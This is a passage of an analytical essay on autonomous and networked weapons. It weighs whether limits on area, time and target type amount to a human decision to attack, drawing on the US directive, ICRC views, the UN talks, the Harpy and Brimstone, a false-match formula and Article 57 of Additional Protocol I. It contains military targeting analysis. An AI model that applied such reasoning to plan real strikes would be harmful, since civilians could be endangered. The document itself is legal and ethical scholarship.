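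By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon did not appear to have published an updated directive, though it may have finished one without releasing it. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 definition still applies, so a type of target does not count as a group.

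## The view that a bounded area and time are enough

On the third view, people decide on an attack by setting where and when it may happen and what kind of object it may hit, and the weapon selects the target within those limits. Suppose the planners authorise attacks on any radar of A's type in the valley between 12:00 and 12:20. Weapon 2 may then turn from launcher B to the pop-up radar D, because D is a radar of that type and is in the valley during that period. It must not attack the command vehicle E, which is not a radar, or follow a radar out of the valley.

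*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Limiting the area and time reduces that uncertainty but does not remove it.

The view has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the strong version, once people have fixed the place, the period and the kind of object, they have decided on everything that fits. In the weak version, these bounds are necessary but not sufficient, and people must also choose the targets or exercise judgement in some other way.

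### Who holds which version

The Department of Defense holds the weak version of this view. Its directive requires weapons to complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that fits what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator.

This requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons. An operator has already selected the targets of these weapons, so the time and area limits can hardly substitute for that selection. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, the limits are one of seven things officials must verify before formal development.

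The directive sets no maximum area or time. A zone of 1,000 square kilometres and a search of several hours could both comply if the commander intended them. But an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its intended surroundings or targets change beyond what the earlier approval covers. Approval to hunt warships in the open ocean might therefore not extend to hunting them in a crowded harbour.

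The ICRC also considers limits on area and time necessary. According to Sari, it wants restrictions on the types of target, the duration and area of operations, and the situations in which armed forces use autonomous weapons. It regards an attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, and expects that person to assess every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The limits are meant to keep this assessment manageable. Someone might be able to make it for a stretch of desert over ten minutes, but nobody could for a whole province over a week.

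In a working paper for the UN talks in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature". These are inherently military objects, such as tanks and warships. A bridge or a farmhouse can become a military objective, but only because of its location or how an army is using it.

Sari objects that the person activating the weapon has no particular object to assess yet. However tight the bounds, that person can judge only a kind of object in a place, and the weapon's sensors must determine whether a given object is of that kind.

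Marco Sassòli, an international lawyer whom Sari quotes, comes closest to the strong version. He thinks planners can be far from an attack in time and place "as long as they define the parameters according to which the robot attacks" and ensure that it has the information it needs to apply them. This second condition is demanding because it excludes any limit that the weapon can't check. But Sassòli is describing what the law permits, so one could accept his position without agreeing that the planners had decided on each target.

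### Area and time limits in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 a group of government experts concluded that states should limit the types of target these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

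The group's later and more detailed draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), proposed limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements, and said that states should confine the weapons to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects. Without the limit on engagements, a large group of weapons could stay within the limits on area and time and still attack all the radars in a valley that turned out to contain a dozen.

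Under the draft, a weapon should also be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. This requirement would presumably stop networked weapons from extending their own zone to follow a radar. It is less clear whether the requirement would stop software from applying a rule, loaded by planners, that raises the value of the radio mast, C, from 3 to 12 when the mast starts transmitting.

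The draft listed these limits among the measures for ensuring human judgement and control, which fits the weak version. It also stated that a weapon can count as autonomous even when a human operator sets its target parameters.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, made a similar distinction on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the weapon determines its own targets. On that reading, as under the US directive, radars of A's type in the valley are a category, not a group.

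The experts adopted their final report by consensus the same day, after late changes. A week later Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The December draft is therefore better evidence of what states were considering than of what they accepted. Some limits on target types, duration and scope may well have survived, because the chair said on 3 September that one paragraph of the revised draft was essentially in line with the 2023 report, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

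Governments also disagreed about how much people should be able to do once a weapon is operating. According to another UN transcript, one delegation objected to wording that would have people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. It said this was impossible in practice and contradicted the notion of autonomy. Türkiye accepted the final report on the understanding that weapons could perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Russia wanted each state to decide its own forms of control. The peace organisation WILPF reported that in March the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

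If people can't intervene after release, whatever bounds they set beforehand have to remain suitable for the whole flight.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that states gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported at the UN General Assembly the month before.

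About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one country can block them. The talks have therefore produced no binding limit on the area or duration of an autonomous attack, and the December draft gave no figure for either.

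### The Harpy and Brimstone

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area while it looks for a target. Sari describes how it works, relying largely on the manufacturer. Operators program a loitering area before launch. The Harpy flies there, searches for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. When it confirms a match, it dives onto the radar. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy automatically aborts the attack.

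Operators don't need to know where any radar is when they launch a Harpy. According to an article that Sari cites, it can search for 2.5 hours and fly more than 300 miles. These are the weapon's capabilities, and operators could set a smaller area.

The Harpy is a good example for the strong version because the signal it detects is also the reason for the attack. An active enemy air-defence radar threatens aircraft, and the Harpy finds it by its transmissions. People decide before launch which radars count as hostile and how close a match must be. A valley full of trucks would hardly affect what the Harpy attacks, since trucks don't transmit radar signals.

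However, the signal doesn't show whether the radar is beside a hospital or in an empty field. If a neutral neighbour operates the same model as the enemy, the signal may not show whose radar it is either, so the operators would have to keep the loitering area well away from the border.

Brimstone, a British missile made by MBDA, was built to attack armoured vehicles. In its original radar-guided mode, a crew can fire several missiles towards a column without assigning each one to a vehicle. The crew or planners set a zone, and the missile starts searching only when it reaches that zone, so it can fly over friendly troops on the way. It searches for a radar return that resembles that of an armoured vehicle, and destroys itself if it finds none. Britain and MBDA do not seem to have published the size of the zones used in combat.

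Brimstone is more tightly bounded in time than the Harpy, because it crosses its zone quickly and cannot circle for hours. But a tank's radar return doesn't show whose tank it is. Britain later added laser guidance, which lets someone mark the particular vehicle to be hit. This was useful in Afghanistan, where the target might be a pickup truck in civilian traffic. A zone could be enough for a tank column in open country, but a person had to identify a single truck in traffic.

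The kind of object is the hardest of the three bounds for a weapon to apply. A weapon can check its position by satellite navigation, although an enemy can jam the signal, and the time by a clock, but it has to infer the kind of object from sensor data. Sari contrasts the Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like. An object's appearance is only indirect evidence that it is a military target, so a bound such as "mobile air-defence systems" is only as reliable as the software's ability to recognise them.

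### How area and time add false matches

The size of an area matters because a larger one usually contains more objects that a weapon could mistake for a target. A simple formula gives the expected number of mistakes:

expected false matches = density of other objects × area × chance of mistaking one for a target

Suppose a valley has 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the weapon wrongly identifies as targets 2% of those it examines. A search of 100 square kilometres covers 50 vehicles and produces an average of 1 false match. A search of 10 square kilometres covers 5 vehicles and produces an average of 0.1.

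An expected number of 1 is an average, so there could be no mistakes or several. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 64% in the larger zone and 10% in the smaller one.

At the same invented density and error rate, there would be about 1.6 false matches in the 62-square-mile box that LOCAAS could search and 0.0007 in the area that a single CBU-105 covers. Engineers would have to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.2% to reduce false matches in the 100-square-kilometre zone to 0.1 without shrinking it.

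The share of matches that are wrong also depends on the number of real targets. Suppose the zone contains one real radar, which the weapon has a 90% chance of recognising. In the larger zone, the expected result is 0.9 correct matches and 1 false one, so more than half of the expected matches are wrong. In the smaller zone, only a tenth are wrong. Planners who don't know where the radar is can't simply choose the smaller zone, though, because the radar may be outside it.

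Time adds to the problem because vehicles keep arriving. Every new one is another chance for a mistake, even if another vehicle has just left. If r vehicles enter the zone each hour and the search lasts T hours, the formula becomes:

expected false matches = (density × area + r × T) × chance of a mistake

Suppose a road carries 20 new vehicles an hour into the zone, regardless of the zone's size. The table shows the expected false matches for different search times, including the 2.5 hours reported for the Harpy.

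| Zone | A single moment | Half an hour | 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 km² | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Shrinking the zone to a tenth of its size cuts false matches at a single moment by 90%. Over a 2.5-hour search, it cuts them by only 45%, because most vehicles in the smaller zone arrive by road during the search. A small zone with a busy road can therefore produce more false matches than a much larger zone that the weapon searches only briefly.

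The formula assumes vehicles are spread evenly, but civilian traffic gathers on roads and in villages, often where military vehicles are too. It also assumes a fixed error rate, which can rise with enemy decoys or in weather and terrain that the engineers never tested. If the weapon looks at the same vehicle several times, the chance of a mistake may grow with each look. Weapons that share reports or software may also repeat one another's errors.

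A false match does not always lead to an attack. A weapon with one warhead can strike only once, however many objects it mistakes for targets, and a rule that requires a second look may prevent even that strike. But the formula doesn't count the people a correct strike might kill, such as those in a house next to the targeted radar.

If the weapon mistakes a bus for a radar, the bus was inside the valley and within the time limit, but it was not a kind of object the planners authorised. Even on the strong version, they decided only to accept some risk of hitting such an object, not to attack this one. They can accept that risk properly only if they know roughly how large it is. A planner who calculates that the expected number of false matches is 1 and accepts it has made a different decision from one who draws the same zone without estimating that number.

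### Where force may fall and why

The main objection to the strong version is that bounds limit where and when force may be used but are not a reason to attack a particular object. Someone who authorises an attack on D should be able to explain why D is worth attacking, and its presence in a valley at 12:10 does not explain that.

The kind of object is part of that explanation. If the enemy's air-defence radars threaten every aircraft that enters the area, the same reason for attacking applies to A, D and any radar not yet found. The ICRC's restriction to inherently military objects makes sense here because it limits autonomous weapons to kinds of target that there is usually a general reason to attack. A general reason would be much harder to give for bridges or trucks, because the reason for attacking them depends on who is using them at the time.

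But a general reason has exceptions. D could be next to a school, or its crew could be trying to surrender. The commander might also prefer to leave the last radar working because its transmissions provide useful intelligence. Someone looking at D might notice the school that a planner who only drew a line around the valley would miss.

Supporters of the strong version can reply that in some places there is little left to notice. If an enemy flotilla is in mid-ocean, with almost no other ships for a hundred miles, nearly any vessel that a weapon finds there will be an enemy warship, so the bounds almost entirely determine what it attacks. With one other vessel per 1,000 square kilometres and the same 2% error rate, the formula gives 0.02 expected false matches for a zone of 1,000 square kilometres. That is a fiftieth of the number for the 100-square-kilometre valley, although the zone is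 ten times as large.

This reply is right about the empty ocean, but the boundary works there because someone has good evidence about what is inside it, perhaps from a patrol aircraft or a satellite. The same boundary around a busy strait would do very little to determine what the weapon will find. If a fishing boat sails into the mid-ocean area, the bounds no longer determine what the weapon will find there either, even though they haven't changed.

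Deserts are a less convincing example than oceans. People cross a desert by its few usable routes, and military vehicles often use the same ones, so the road that the weapon is searching could carry a steady stream of trucks even if the desert as a whole is almost empty.

The strong version is therefore plausible only when people have current evidence that anything the weapon is likely to match is something they would be willing to attack. They have then judged the contents of the area, even if they haven't picked out each object. That is close to choosing a group of targets, which may be why the strong version seems so reasonable at sea. Without that evidence, setting the bounds limits the damage a weapon can do but isn't a decision about what it hits.

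Evidence about an area also goes out of date, and a time limit on the weapon's search limits only part of the delay between the last check and the strike. A gliding bomb like those in Golden Horde might be in the air for 200 seconds. If 20 vehicles enter the valley each hour, about one would arrive in that time. But if the planners last checked the valley ten hours before release, 200 vehicles may have arrived before the flight began, so someone would need to check again shortly before release.

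## What the law of armed conflict asks, and who answers for a changed target

A planner who checks the valley again shortly before release is also meeting a legal duty. The law of armed conflict requires people to verify what they are about to attack and to call off the attack if the facts change. It is less clear whether a check made before release can cover a target the weapon switches to afterwards.

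### The rules that bear on a switch

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties in detail. Its main rules for networked weapons are:

- Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".
- Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including any that people do not direct "at a specific military objective".
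- Article 51 also bans bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or a similarly populated area, as a single objective.
- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

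Whether an object is a military objective depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time", so a target can lose that status after planners have listed it.

The United States is not a party to the protocol (Schmitt, 2013), but it is still subject to customary international law, the rules that states have come to follow as legally binding. *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2024) explains that a country outside the protocol may need to consult custom to learn which rules bind it.

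The Department of Defense sets out its reading of the law in its law of war manual. The July 2023 revision describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also adds a subsection on feasible precautions for verifying targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). When time is short, personnel may act on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time", according to the update as quoted by The Debrief.

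If a bomb switches to the pop-up radar D, a person must have made the good-faith assessment earlier, because the software can't act in good faith. That person made it when loading the description of D's type, using the information available then.

### One attack or several

Article 49 does not define how many strikes make up one attack. If a crew releases three weapons at targets A, B and C, a lawyer could count one attack or three. If the salvo is one attack, planners who verified all three targets beforehand may have done what the law requires, whichever weapon strikes which target. If each strike is a separate attack, weapon 3 starts a new attack when it turns from C to A, and that attack may need its own checks.

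In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing first prepared for UN talks in 2016, Roff and Moyes (2021) argue for a narrow definition of "attack". They infer from Article 57 that people must use their judgement for each attack, so a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. A general's orders for a whole campaign are not enough, because they place this judgement at the tactical level. They warn that if lawyers stretched "attack" to cover everything an autonomous weapon did over a wide area, commanders would know too little about each place where they were using force.

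However, Roff and Moyes concede that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. They leave open how close together the objects must be and how long an attack may last. Article 36 (2024), the group Moyes worked for when he co-wrote the briefing, still builds its proposed rules around individual attacks.

Their argument therefore doesn't clearly forbid a switch among three nearby targets within a minute or two, but long searches are much harder to reconcile with it. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can reportedly stay in the air for up to nine hours, and it would be hard to call everything it might do in that time one attack.

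Article 57 gives some support to the larger unit because it refers to verifying "the objectives" of "an attack", which suggests that one attack can have several objectives. But the same wording requires people to verify all of them, so counting the salvo as one attack may let planners do the checks together before release, but not skip any.

So the dispute over the unit matters less than it appears. The planners verified A, B and C, and a switch among them can rely on those checks if circumstances have not changed. Nobody verified D on either count, unless checking the type of object and the place can stand in for checking D itself.

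ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that every possible strike must be lawful, which also requires commanders to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and impact. With good current evidence about the valley, commanders might be able to satisfy that rule without having seen D. The ICRC also holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that judgment to a machine.

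Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require human judgement. He says a future weapon might do that analysis as well as a person, or better, and points out that states have reached no consensus that the law requires human involvement in selecting targets.

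Jensen may be right that the rules are more specific about what to work out than about how. But they are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase that does not naturally describe a bomb. His argument is also mainly about future weapons. A seeker that detects only jammers can't detect a family sheltering beside D, so a Golden Horde bomb would fail the analysis that Jensen thinks a better machine might pass.

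The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, a blog post that does not represent the organisation's official position, argues instead that a weapon running software is carrying out an earlier human decision process, because people wrote the software. It presents the choice as one between a decision someone makes live and one already encoded. The post accepts that the earlier decisions may be broader and "more policy-like" than the choice of an individual target.

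That is a fair description of loading "any radar of A's type in the valley". But a reader commenting below the post questioned whether a programmer's choices correspond to a finding that a particular object is a military objective. For D they don't, because the programmers supplied a method for making such findings but did not know of D.

This doesn't make the bomb itself unlawful. Wood (2025) argues that the principle of distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military targets, regulates how people use weapons more than the weapons themselves. A planner could lawfully launch the bomb with three verified targets, but could break the law by sending the same bomb to look for radars beside a crowded road.

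### Harm, separate targets and ties

Whether a salvo counts as one attack or several also affects how people weigh civilian harm. Suppose targets A and B are valuable and isolated, while C is a minor radio mast next to occupied houses. If the salvo is one attack, the harm at C may look small compared with the advantage of destroying all three. If people weigh each strike separately, the harm at C may well be excessive.

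The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful prevents this kind of averaging. But weighing strikes one by one can miss harm that only a combination of them would cause, as when they hit both of the electricity substations that supply a hospital. People need to weigh the strikes both individually and together, whether they call each strike or the whole group an attack.

The ban on treating separate objectives as one is aimed at area bombing, such as flattening a town because it contains a barracks, a factory and a rail yard. Three bombs that each hit a different radar in the town don't break this rule, even if two of them trade targets. Planners could break it by drawing a box around a district, giving it a single value and letting the bombs strike anywhere inside.

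This limits the view that choosing a set of targets is enough. Planners can select three objects together, but in a populated area, calling them a group doesn't make them one target.

Another paragraph of Article 57 affects assignment rules more directly. When people can choose between several military objectives for a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack they expect to endanger civilians least. Suppose the one remaining weapon can reach either A, in an open field, or D, beside a farmhouse, and each target is worth 10. The assignment rule treats this as a tie and might send the weapon to D because D is closer, although the law favours A.

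To apply the legal rule, the software needs an estimate of the danger to civilians at each target, and nobody has made one for D. The planners could load a default that makes any unexamined target lose every tie. It would probably have to cover near-ties too, because the law refers to a "similar" advantage and a score of 11 against 10 may mean very little.

### When only the weapon sees the change

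Weapon 2 might carry a camera and detect a bus stopping beside A, 30 seconds before weapon 3 is due to hit, while the crew and the planners know nothing of the bus. Article 57 requires someone to cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the civilian harm would be excessive, but does not specify to whom.

If a fact becomes apparent only when a person notices it, nobody has broken the rule. That reading would reward armed forces for buying weapons that send them as little information as possible. If a sensor reading is enough, the software may have to assess whether the expected harm to the passengers is excessive compared with the value of the radar, and the ICRC reserves that sort of judgement for people.

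A more workable approach is to make most of the decision earlier. Article 57 also requires planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. If the weapons can detect large vehicles and exchange messages, planners could load a rule that any weapon must divert when a vehicle stops within a certain distance of its target. The software would then only have to measure the distance, because the planners would already have chosen a cautious response.

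Even supporters of strong human control leave room for this. Roff and Moyes want a means of timely intervention "by either another system, process, or human", and they accept that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. The ICRC wants effective human supervision, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. It reports that human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. A Golden Horde bomb that nobody could reach after release would lack that supervision.

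Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers a child who walks into a building after someone has fired at it. For most of the history of long-range weapons, she writes, people have regarded such a death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired did their best with what they knew. She thinks it would seem just for a projectile to abort its attack by itself. If such weapons become available, an attacker who could have used one and didn't may be harder to excuse.

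Aborting an attack and choosing another target are separate acts. If weapon 3 turns away from A because of the bus, it avoids the harm at A whether it then flies to a failsafe location or to D. The duty to cancel the attack on A therefore does not authorize an attack on D. A sensible play would also require much less evidence to abort than to choose a new target, since a mistaken abort usually wastes only a bomb and an opportunity to strike.

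Such a rule works only if the weapon can detect the danger and act on it. A seeker built to find jammers would not detect the bus. Even a weapon that did detect it could fail to turn away if its new commands didn't reach the navigation system, as happened in Golden Horde's first test.

### Whose decision it was

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof describes targeting as work spread over many people. Van Diggelen and colleagues relay a similar account that divides the chain of decisions into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack. They conclude that there is no single moral decision maker. Networked weapons add to this chain the people who write the plays.

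| Who | What they contribute | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Planners | The targets, values, zone and preloaded rules | What will be near each target at impact |
| Commander | Approval, its conditions and acceptance of the risk | How the software breaks ties or treats doubtful detections |
| Launching crew | A last check of the conditions, and the release | Which target each weapon will reach |
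| Authors of the plays | The assignment methods and default settings | Which objects the weapons will meet |

The people who write the plays make the same choice for every mission, so an engineer who sets a tie-breaking rule may affect hundreds of strikes without hearing about any of them. Article 57's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" easily covers planners and commanders but hardly fits this engineer. A commander who adopts a play should therefore treat its settings as part of the decision, and someone has to explain those settings to the commander first.

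Roff and Moyes' insistence on the tactical level creates a difficulty in planned strikes, where the crew are closest to the attack but may know the least about the targets. It seems more sensible to count the people who planned the particular strike, even if they work far away, but not a general who only ordered the destruction of the enemy's air defences. Article 57 supports this by naming those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it.

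In the planned strike, the crew accepted an assignment that others had drawn up. They never had a choice between the mast and the radar, so they don't lose one when weapon 3 turns from C to A.

The crew loses some of the value of its last check. It may have looked at the ground around C and would have held fire if a bus had been there. Unless someone told the crew that weapon 3 might go to A, it had no reason to make the same check at A for that weapon's arrival time. A briefing on every target each weapon could strike would help, because the crew could then hold back the salvo if any of those targets looked unsafe. The ICRC expects people who execute an attack, as well as those who plan it, to determine whether it is lawful, and a crew can hardly do that for targets it doesn't know about.

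The answer is different when an aircraft waits over a battlefield and its crew identify the targets themselves. The crew then choose a target because of what they saw, and a weapon that switches to D overrides that choice. The same play can therefore override a crew's decision on one mission and barely affect it on another.

The US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 puts responsibility on commanders, whatever automated tools they use. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, "commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" within their area of operations, and for compliance with the law of war. Networked weapons adjust priorities and timing in flight, so a commander would answer for a re-ranking of targets that he or she never saw.

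The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but Bloomberg found that it does not provide them. Its rule on commanders makes them answerable for a strike without ensuring that they understood the weapon well enough to be held responsible fairly.

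### A directive signed in advance

To give commanders that understanding, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when people can't intervene in what an autonomous system does. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can sign advance care directives that set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

Before signing a directive, a commander would simulate possible events with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down the fast ones so people could follow each step. The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also require the system to keep records for later review. Devitt expects the commander to know how the system reasons,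 what its "plays" are and when it will halt.

In the valley example, the directive might authorise attacks on radars of A's type between 12:00 and 12:20. It would also record how sure the software must be of a target. A commander who adopted the 100-point penalty for a false target would be taking responsibility for a threshold of just over 96%, which otherwise only an engineer might know.

The confidence percentage shows how well an object fits the software's model, and it can be badly wrong in conditions the engineers did not test. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck when the object is a cardboard cut-out designed to fool it. The team preparing the directive would have to simulate decoys as well as real radars.

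Suppose weapon 2 strikes D, and D turns out to be a civilian weather radar. If the team had considered weather radars and the commander accepted the risk, the commander should answer for the strike. If the manufacturer knew that the software misidentified weather radars as targets and didn't disclose it, the commander's agreement was based on misleading information. On Devitt's account, a person who lacks the relevant facts can't bear full moral responsibility, so much of the blame would move to those who hid them.

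If D is an enemy radar after all, the directive has worked as intended. Even so, the commander approved a policy that covered D rather than choosing D as a target.

Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition near death changes quickly and in ways that are hard to foresee. She suggests that autonomous systems may be easier to plan for because people can restrict what the systems do, and because a machine can't change its mind about the agreement.

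The restriction is a real advantage, but it also means the weapon can't adapt when its directive no longer makes sense. A doctor can notice the problem and talk to the family, whereas a bomb will carry on. The comparison also has a moral weakness, because a patient signs for his or her own body while a commander signs for strikes on other people, which is a reason to authorise less in advance than a patient might. Devitt argues only that any justified use of an autonomous weapon ought to have a directive, not that having one makes the weapon acceptable.

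### Reasons and understanding

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behavior must follow the relevant reasons of the people behind it, and the outcome must be traceable to someone who understood the system. As Devitt explains in her 2021 chapter, they draw on "guidance control" from the philosophy of free will. People have guidance control over an action if they can reason about it beforehand, change their plans for ethical reasons, and decide by their own reasoning.

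The planners want to destroy radars because radars threaten aircraft. To test whether a strike on D follows that reason, we can ask what the weapon would have done if D had posed no such threat. A weapon that checks only the signal would still have attacked if D had been a decoy transmitter. It would also have attacked if D had been beside a school, which the planners would have counted as a reason to hold back. The strike therefore follows their reasons only in part, even if D is a real radar in an empty field.

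If a decoy draws weapon 2 to a spot where a real radar happens to be, with its transmitter off, the commander gets the intended result even though the software misidentified what it detected. A run of successful strikes is therefore weaker evidence of human control than it might seem.

An attack limited to named targets can fail this test too. Dropping C could break the planners' promise to the helicopter crew even though the weapons stayed within the list. But a weapon that hunts warships in an empty ocean may act closely in line with its planners' reasons without any list.

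The second condition is difficult because the work is divided between an engineer who understands the software and a planner who understands the valley, and neither has the other's knowledge. What they know helps only if someone combines it before release. Devitt considers making a whole team responsible, but she stresses tying military actions to specific people, partly so that outsiders can judge whether those actions were appropriate.

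An advance control directive could provide the person the second condition requires, because someone would have to study the system and sign the directive. It could still fail the first condition, because a commander might understand every play and sign a set of values that leaves out the school.

### Sparrow's objection

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon did. Its programmers could not foresee its choices, the commander could not control them, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

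A commander can arguably be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing how it will turn out. An artillery officer doesn't know exactly where each shell will land, but still answers for firing close to a village. Likewise, a commander who authorises a search with one expected false match answers for accepting that risk, and one who never asked how many false matches to expect has even less excuse.

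This reply works fairly well for Golden Horde, because people wrote and tested its plays beforehand. Roff compares near-term autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. An animal chooses its own path, but its handler can still be at fault for training it badly.

Criminal punishment is harder to secure. Roff and Moyes report an argument that a commander might at most be guilty of recklessness when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, and add that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. If they are right, a commander could be to blame for carelessly drawing a zone without having committed an international crime. They suggest building on existing ideas such as strict liability and dereliction of duty, which states could use to narrow this gap.

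Sparrow's argument is stronger against weapons that keep learning after activation, because the person who signed for such a weapon may not know how it has changed since. The ICRC wants a ban on weapons whose behaviour people can't sufficiently understand or predict. Groups of simpler weapons can also behave in ways that nobody intended, and Devitt accepts that a directive might not explain every such case.

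Investigators could also blame the wrong person. Devitt calls a capable soldier who loses awareness and control inside a complicated system a "cooked apple", as distinct from a bad one, and the launching crew could easily end up in that position. If weapon 3 kills people near A, investigators may start with the crew because they released it. The crew should answer for the release and for the checks they were able to make. If nobody told them that the weapon might go to A, the commander who approved the rule should answer for the switch.
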